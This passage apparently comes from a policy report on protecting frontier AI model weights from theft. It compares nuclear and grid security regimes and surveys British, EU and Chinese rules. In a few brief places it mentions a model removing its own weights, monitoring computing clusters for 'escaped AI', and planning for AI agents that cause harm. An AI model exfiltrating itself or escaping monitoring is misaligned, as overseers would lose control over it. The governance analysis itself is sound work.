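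| Commercial advanced AI | No public ranking. A classified test rates hacking ability, not the need for protection | Hostile states under section 6601, with no fixed strength | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it | None for weak security alone, apart from contract terms |

### What would transfer to AI

Ranking by consequence would transfer well to AI, provided planners kept separate rankings for theft and disruption, as the chemical programme did. A model with exceptional hacking skills would rank high for theft even if it had no customers, so officials could focus on limiting who can copy its weights. They could put guards and spare transformers at a data centre that serves hospitals, which would rank high for disruption even if it held only old models.

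Defining the attacker would make security claims easier to check. A developer can now promise "strong" protection without saying whom it should stop. The definition could start from RAND's five categories of attacker or the SL5 Task Force's hypothetical team of 1,000 people with $1 billion. An inspector could then ask whether the defences would stop that attacker, and a company could know when it had done enough.

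The nuclear rules also suggest a way to divide security work between company and state. A plant operator defends against attackers up to a stated strength, and the government accepts responsibility for stronger ones. For AI, officials might require developers to reach SL3 on their own and provide help beyond it. H.R. 3919 would have had the NSA look for such a dividing line. The split is harder to apply to AI because a plant's guards only have to hold off an assault until help arrives, while a hacker may finish copying a model before the government knows anything is wrong.

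Mock attacks would transfer to AI developers with small changes. A testing team could try to steal a harmless file, the same size as the model weights and kept in the same storage system, under the conditions real intruders would face. The exercise would test the alarms, the night staff and the limits on outgoing data together, whereas a paper audit examines them one at a time. Memorandum 11 already lets the government offer joint exercises, but a developer can decline, and nobody can make it fix what the testers find.

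The cost should also be manageable. The United States has just over 50 nuclear power sites, and the commission stations inspectors at each. Fewer than about ten companies train the most capable AI models, though each may use many buildings.

### What would not transfer

Nuclear sites can check for theft by counting their material. If a fuel plant starts the month with 100 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If it finds only 85, either the measurements are wrong or somebody has taken 5 kilograms, which is enough to fall into the strictest security category. Copying an AI model's files leaves the originals in place, so a developer can't discover the theft by counting them and has to detect the act of copying.

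AI also differs from the power grid in that adding sites can make theft more likely. Engineers make the grid more reliable by adding spare lines and generators, so that no single failure matters much. A developer can likewise keep its service running through a bombing or a power cut by putting copies of a model in many data centres, but a thief who steals any one copy has the whole model. If 20 sites each have an independent 1 per cent chance of theft in a year, the chance that the model is stolen at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. A regulator that ordered AI companies to add backup sites, as a grid regulator reasonably might, could therefore increase the risk of theft.

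Rules may also fall behind the technology. The Defense Department announced its certification scheme in 2019 and began putting it into contracts in November 2025. By then NIST had replaced the version of the standard behind the scheme's second level. Reactors change slowly enough for a rule to remain useful for decades, but a leading AI model can lose most of its advantage within a year. Developers have also changed how they connect data centres in less time than the certification took to reach contracts. Performance standards like those for chemical sites would stay useful longer than a list of required equipment. For example, a rule that nobody should be able to remove the weights in less than a month would still make sense after developers switched chips. The minimum time would need regular review, however, because the size of the models also changes.

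### Should the government designate AI as critical infrastructure?

The fullest argument for a new sector is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov. It applies a four-part test that CISA proposed in 2021. The criteria are that the sector's assets serve a common function, that their disruption would be debilitating, that existing rules fail to manage the risks, and that the sector would benefit from the coordination a designation brings. Kelly and Maksimov think AI meets all four. Government, banks and power companies increasingly use it, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect many of them at once.

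Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give it a lead agency, which could develop security standards with companies and decide which companies were systemically important. Intelligence agencies would assess the risks to the sector. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that Maksimov wants CISA to lead because it already works across industries. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, said in the article that designated industries also get often free federal help such as incident response, security software and threat intelligence.

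American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a narrower proposal, to designate AI data centres as the 17th critical infrastructure sector and set federal minimum standards for their physical and digital security. This fits the legal definition of critical infrastructure better, since an attacker can plainly destroy or disable a building. The industry's concentration strengthens the case. Montgomery testified that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63 per cent of the data-centre market, and that a mistake at Amazon in October 2025 disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies. That was a failure of ordinary cloud services, so it is better evidence for protecting data centres in general than for singling out AI.

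CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, disagrees with designating AI itself as critical infrastructure. He sees AI as a product of infrastructure, though he said the communications networks and data centres behind it are "probably critical", according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. CISA is shifting its focus from whole sectors to the "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most harm. In June, Andersen also said CISA would tell operators more specifically which assets to protect and how, CyberScoop reports. On this view, a list of a few crucial data centres would be more useful than a new sector with thousands of members.

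Previous attempts to add sectors also give some reason for doubt. The Biden administration considered space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biological materials and methods) but left both out in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of many other sectors and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no adequate regulator and faces unusual dangers, such as the theft of weights. That answers the bioeconomy objection better than the space one, because Kelly and Maksimov themselves stress that AI has spread thoroughly through other sectors, and officials left space out for a similar reason.

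Hayden expects frontier models to be designated critical infrastructure eventually, in a new sector or an existing one, but he predicted that agencies would fight over who would lead. Commerce and the Treasury have both taken large roles in AI policy, and the NSA now runs the hacking tests. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive the designation. He warned against telling a new sector to work like the existing 16, because those are "all over the place". *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. A power company needs a plan for when its AI system fails, whatever sector the developer is in.

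Designation as critical infrastructure would help most with data centres whose failure would interrupt essential services, and the case for designating those is fairly strong. It would help much less against theft. It would not create inspections, fines or a defined attacker to defend against, which in the nuclear and grid regimes rest on separate laws. CISA would also be an odd choice to lead the defence against foreign intelligence services, since the NSA knows more about them. And as long as the law defines critical infrastructure by the effects of its "incapacity or destruction", a lead agency could fulfil its task while a developer's weights remained easy to copy. Congress could add theft by a foreign power to the definition for AI, or set security requirements for the most capable models in a separate law.

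## How do Britain, the European Union and China plan?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models, including American developers that sell there, to protect those models from theft. Britain and China rely mainly on general rules for important infrastructure, and most of Britain's rules are not yet in force. None of the three appears to have published a plan that matches the AI Security Playbook in H.R. 3919.

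### Britain's rules for data centres

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to Kiteworks' *UK Cyber Security Bill*. The designation gave operators no new legal duties, but the government promised them a team of officials to watch for threats and priority help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. Britain defines critical national infrastructure as assets whose "loss or compromise" would seriously harm essential services or national security. This wording covers theft more easily than the American phrase "incapacity or destruction", because stealing a model can compromise it without stopping it from running normally.

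The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would create those duties. Its thresholds depend on a site's rated IT load, the power supplied to its computers in normal operation. According to Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation*, the bill would cover data centres that serve outside customers at 1 megawatt or more, and "enterprise" data centres, which serve only their owners, at 10 megawatts or more.

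These thresholds are low for AI training. If a chip and its share of the server need about 1.5 kilowatts, 1 megawatt can run roughly 670 chips and 10 megawatts about 6,700. A training run on 60,000 chips would need 90 megawatts. But an eight-chip server that holds a one-terabyte model needs only about 12 kilowatts, so a small site could keep a copy of valuable weights and fall outside the rules. Electrical load is therefore a poor measure of what a thief could take, though it is a reasonable measure of how much disruption an outage would cause.

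Operators above the thresholds would have to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, take proportionate security measures and report significant incidents. They would send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, copying both to the NCSC, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would also have to tell customers likely to suffer harm, so an AI developer renting space in a British data centre would have a legal right to hear about some break-ins.

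The Bill would widen the range of incidents that must be reported. Current rules require a report only if an incident significantly disrupts a service. Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the new definition would include "pre-positioning", in which attackers enter a network and wait. If a spy secretly copied a model, that might also have to be reported, because the Bill covers serious security breaches even if they don't disrupt a service. But the data-centre operator would have to make the report, and it may be unable to see inside a customer's encrypted systems. An operator that broke the rules could face fines of up to £100,000 a day or a penalty linked to its turnover.

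The Bill would also let the Secretary of State issue "national security directions", according to BCLP's *Meeting the cyber security challenge*. American officials lack this power. If a foreign intelligence service were copying a model from a regulated data centre, a minister could in principle order the operator to disconnect the machines.

None of this was in force in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. Even after the Bill becomes law, the data-centre rules will need secondary legislation and codes of practice, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. Baker McKenzie's *UK Cyber Security Bill* (2026) forecast that the full regime would take effect by 2028.

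Some members of the House of Lords think the Bill is too weak. In November, the House's National Resilience Committee reported that the government "appears complacent" about cyberattacks from Russia, China and Iran, and that the Bill's scope "is limited" (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Lords had already defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the law and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cybersecurity. The register would come closest to naming an attacker, which the data-centre thresholds do not do.

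The government also uses incentives. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant*, published in October 2026, estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030. "Strategic" data centres must meet five groups of tests, including one on national security, to qualify for extra government help. An operator that doesn't want the help can ignore the tests, much as an American company can avoid the Pentagon's security terms by not bidding for its contracts.

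### Britain's work with AI developers

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests leading models before their release. In October the AI minister told Parliament that the government had been negotiating with developers and the US government "to retain access" to unreleased models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The secret American framework had therefore not completely ended Britain's access, but the need to negotiate suggests that the institute depends on the consent of companies and perhaps of the US government.

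The tests mainly check for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and do not measure how hard it would be to steal a model. Companies can get advice on preventing theft from the NCSC and from the National Protective Security Authority, the part of the domestic intelligence service MI5 that deals with physical security and insiders, but they do not have to follow it. However, under the National Security Act 2023, a person who obtains a trade secret for a foreign power can go to prison for up to 14 years.

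Britain's newest response planning concerns AI systems that misbehave. Narayan said the NCSC, the institute and a government department were working out how the state should act when AI agents cause serious harm. He also wanted to consider adding near-miss reporting to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. These plans resemble the voluntary American guidance on control incidents from October 2026.

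In September, ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported. In October, the government proposed a new clause for the Bill. An opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), argued that the clause would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refused.

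The route she describes is narrower than that summary suggests. A developer could come under the law as a "critical supplier" if a regulated organisation, such as an energy company or a data centre, relied on its model. A company with no important British customers would be unlikely to be covered. The clause would still give Britain a formal way to deal with developers abroad, where most frontier models are made, but inspecting a foreign laboratory without its consent would be difficult.

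### The European Union's duty to protect models

The EU's AI Act sets a public threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of this number is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 150 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens, would need about 1.08 × 10²⁵ calculations, just over the threshold.

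A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Unlike with the NSA's classified hacking test, a developer can work out before training starts whether its model will reach the threshold. But the threshold is a cruder measure, because distillation can give a model valuable abilities with much less computing power.

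Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. An introductory passage mentions theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

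The Act does not define "adequate", but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives more detail. The Code is voluntary. Developers may use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign must show compliance in another way (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

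Under the Code, each company must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the company must take account of what its models can do or soon will. The first two groups correspond roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale. The goal must cover foreign intelligence services only if the company expects them to attack. In December the NSA warned that such services were actively targeting AI companies, so a leading American developer would find it hard to claim that it did not expect them.

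The American Section 6601 covers hostile states but not criminals, while the European Code starts with criminals and insiders and lets the developer decide whether to cover hostile states.

The Code also lists particular safeguards, including:

- a record of every device and location that holds the weights
- encryption of stored weights
- background checks on people who could reach them
- independent reviews of the company's security

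A company can substitute other measures that achieve the same aims and can introduce them in stages as its models improve.

Signatories need not apply the security commitment to a model if anybody can download a more capable one, which limits how long the protection lasts. Based on current estimates of the gap between open and closed models, many models would qualify for this exemption within a year. The exemption is sensible for weights but less so for training methods.

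The Code also requires developers to define levels of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one level that none of their current models has reached, and to estimate when their models will reach it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these estimates would give authorities time to prepare. American officials have no equivalent right to an estimate, although a company may volunteer one.

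### Incidents and data centres in the European Union

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of it. The Code expressly counts the removal of model weights as such a breach, whether a thief or the model itself removes them. The imaginary company Alder would probably have had to report the theft in Europe, even though nobody was hurt. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

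The AI Office can demand information, test a model and ultimately restrict its sale in the EU, but it does not investigate espionage. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the EU has no counterpart to the NSA. If a foreign service broke into the French developer Mistral, France's cybersecurity and intelligence agencies would lead the response.

Another law, the NIS2 directive on network security, covers companies that run data centres and cloud services. NIS2 replaced an earlier EU directive entirely, whereas Britain is amending the rules it inherited from that directive, as TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes. NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized and large providers. They must manage physical dangers such as fire and intrusion as well as hacking, and give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. For data centres, detailed rules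 from 2024 count both malicious breaches of confidentiality and compromises of physical access as significant. Large providers can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

NIS2 excludes data centres that a company runs only for itself. If a developer built its own 100-megawatt site in Europe and used it only for training, the site would not be a "data centre service" under the directive, whereas the British Bill would cover a similar site in Britain. The AI Act could fill part of this gap because it covers the infrastructure of a systemic-risk model, but it applies to models that a company places on the European market, so a model that its developer never releases might fall outside both laws.

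The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which concerns physical threats, gave member states until July 2026 to identify critical entities in 11 sectors. Digital infrastructure is one of them, but the directive's main duties do not apply to it. A data-centre company on a national list instead counts as an "essential entity" under NIS2. Enforcement depends on national governments, which have been slow. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline for putting NIS2 into national law, the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully done so.

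### China's emergency planning for AI

China's National Emergency Response Plan, published in February 2025, lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. That April, President Xi Jinping called for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. Neither the plan nor Xi's statement specifies how capable a model must be before the state has to act.

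The more detailed official document is a non-binding emergency guide for generative AI services, which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued in September 2025. It has ten categories of incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. It follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law, which also covers floods and epidemics.

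Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, think the same phases could include much stricter rules for frontier models. Their proposals are not part of the official guidance.

| Phase | What the official guide asks of AI providers | What Zhang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make preparations before an emergency | Set safeguards for each threshold of dangerous ability, and share information about threats |
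| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously, with automatic checks on inputs and outputs | Test models regularly for dangerous abilities, and watch computing clusters for escaped AI |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly to contain the incident | Suspend access to dangerous models and report to regulators |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess the response afterwards | Investigate without assigning blame, and rehearse past incidents |

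Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's existing rules mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security, not catastrophic risk, but they read the national plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. Their reading is plausible, though one entry on the plan's long list does not show what officials are preparing for.

The binding rules support the more cautious reading. Since August 2023, public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to register and pass a security assessment, which includes checks that they uphold "core socialist values". These requirements depend on a service's potential influence on the public, so an unreleased model used only for research could be extremely attractive to a foreign spy without triggering them.

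China has acted on AI risks without a formal threshold. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might delete emails and important production data if it misunderstood an instruction. Because the danger came from a tool that users had installed themselves, the case is weak evidence of how officials would respond to theft.

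### China's critical information infrastructure

China's rules on critical information infrastructure are binding and address theft more directly. Regulations in force since September 2021 cover networks and systems in important fields, such as energy, finance, communications and defence technology, if their destruction, failure or loss of data could seriously harm national security or the public interest. Because the regulations include loss of data, officials have a clear legal basis for protecting assets that a spy might copy.

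Each industry's regulator decides which systems qualify and informs their operators. An operator must set up a dedicated security team, check the backgrounds of people in key posts and assess its risks at least once a year. Its purchases of products that could affect national security must pass a government review. Outsiders may not probe the systems for weaknesses without permission. The Ministry of Public Security supervises the protection work, and the Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates it.

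Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to tell their regulator and the police about a relatively serious cyber incident within one hour. The short deadline gives the state an early chance to intervene, but engineers who have just found unusual traffic may know almost nothing worth reporting.

The Chinese government does not publish a full list of protected systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes the data centres of Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. A cloud provider that serves the government or banks seems more likely to be listed than a young AI company. Developers that release their model weights have little need to protect those files, but they still need to protect their unpublished methods and unreleased models.

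Other Chinese actions suggest strong concern about foreign suppliers and the loss of know-how. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. If that report was correct, China was using a measure that RAND's researchers later proposed for protecting research insights.

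### How the American approach differs

| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets named | Data centres | Models, their physical infrastructure, and commercial data-centre and cloud services | Critical networks and systems, including their data |
| What triggers state involvement | A site's electrical load (once the Bill is in force) | 10²⁵ training calculations, or the size of a service provider | Designation by an industry regulator, or a service's influence on the public |
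| Who responds | Ofcom and the NCSC | The AI Office for models, national agencies for break-ins and espionage | Industry regulators, the police and the Cyberspace Administration |
| What is binding in December 2026 | General laws, with the data-centre duties still to come | The AI Act, and NIS2 through national laws | The infrastructure regulations, incident reporting, and assessment of public AI services |

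Unlike American federal law, EU law says commercial developers can be punished for weak protection of a leading model, and it provides for thefts to be reported before anyone is hurt. The AI Act applies to any company that sells in Europe, so OpenAI and Anthropic already have a legal duty under it to guard their weights, even though their most valuable models may be in American data centres. The Commission would find it difficult to check those data centres without the companies' cooperation.

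China and the EU also place general security duties on operators of important data centres, and Britain is about to do so. In the United States, similar duties usually come from a contract or from rules for a particular industry. Foreign definitions of critical infrastructure are wider, which makes it easier to treat a quiet theft as a national problem. This approach may also slow access to new technology. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. The figures do not show how many of those delays resulted from security rules.

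The United States involves its intelligence services more openly. Section 6601 and Memorandum 11 both give the NSA a role in protecting AI from theft. British agencies provide some similar help, but Parliament has not specifically assigned them this task for AI. The EU has no such agency, so it cannot offer the same help centrally. China publishes too little about its security services for a comparison.

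American officials also have more direct influence over the companies that make most of the leading models. In June they effectively shut down two of Anthropic's models worldwide with one letter, while Britain had to negotiate for its scientists to see new models before release. The United States has a test specifically for hacking ability, which identifies a dangerous model better than counting training calculations does.
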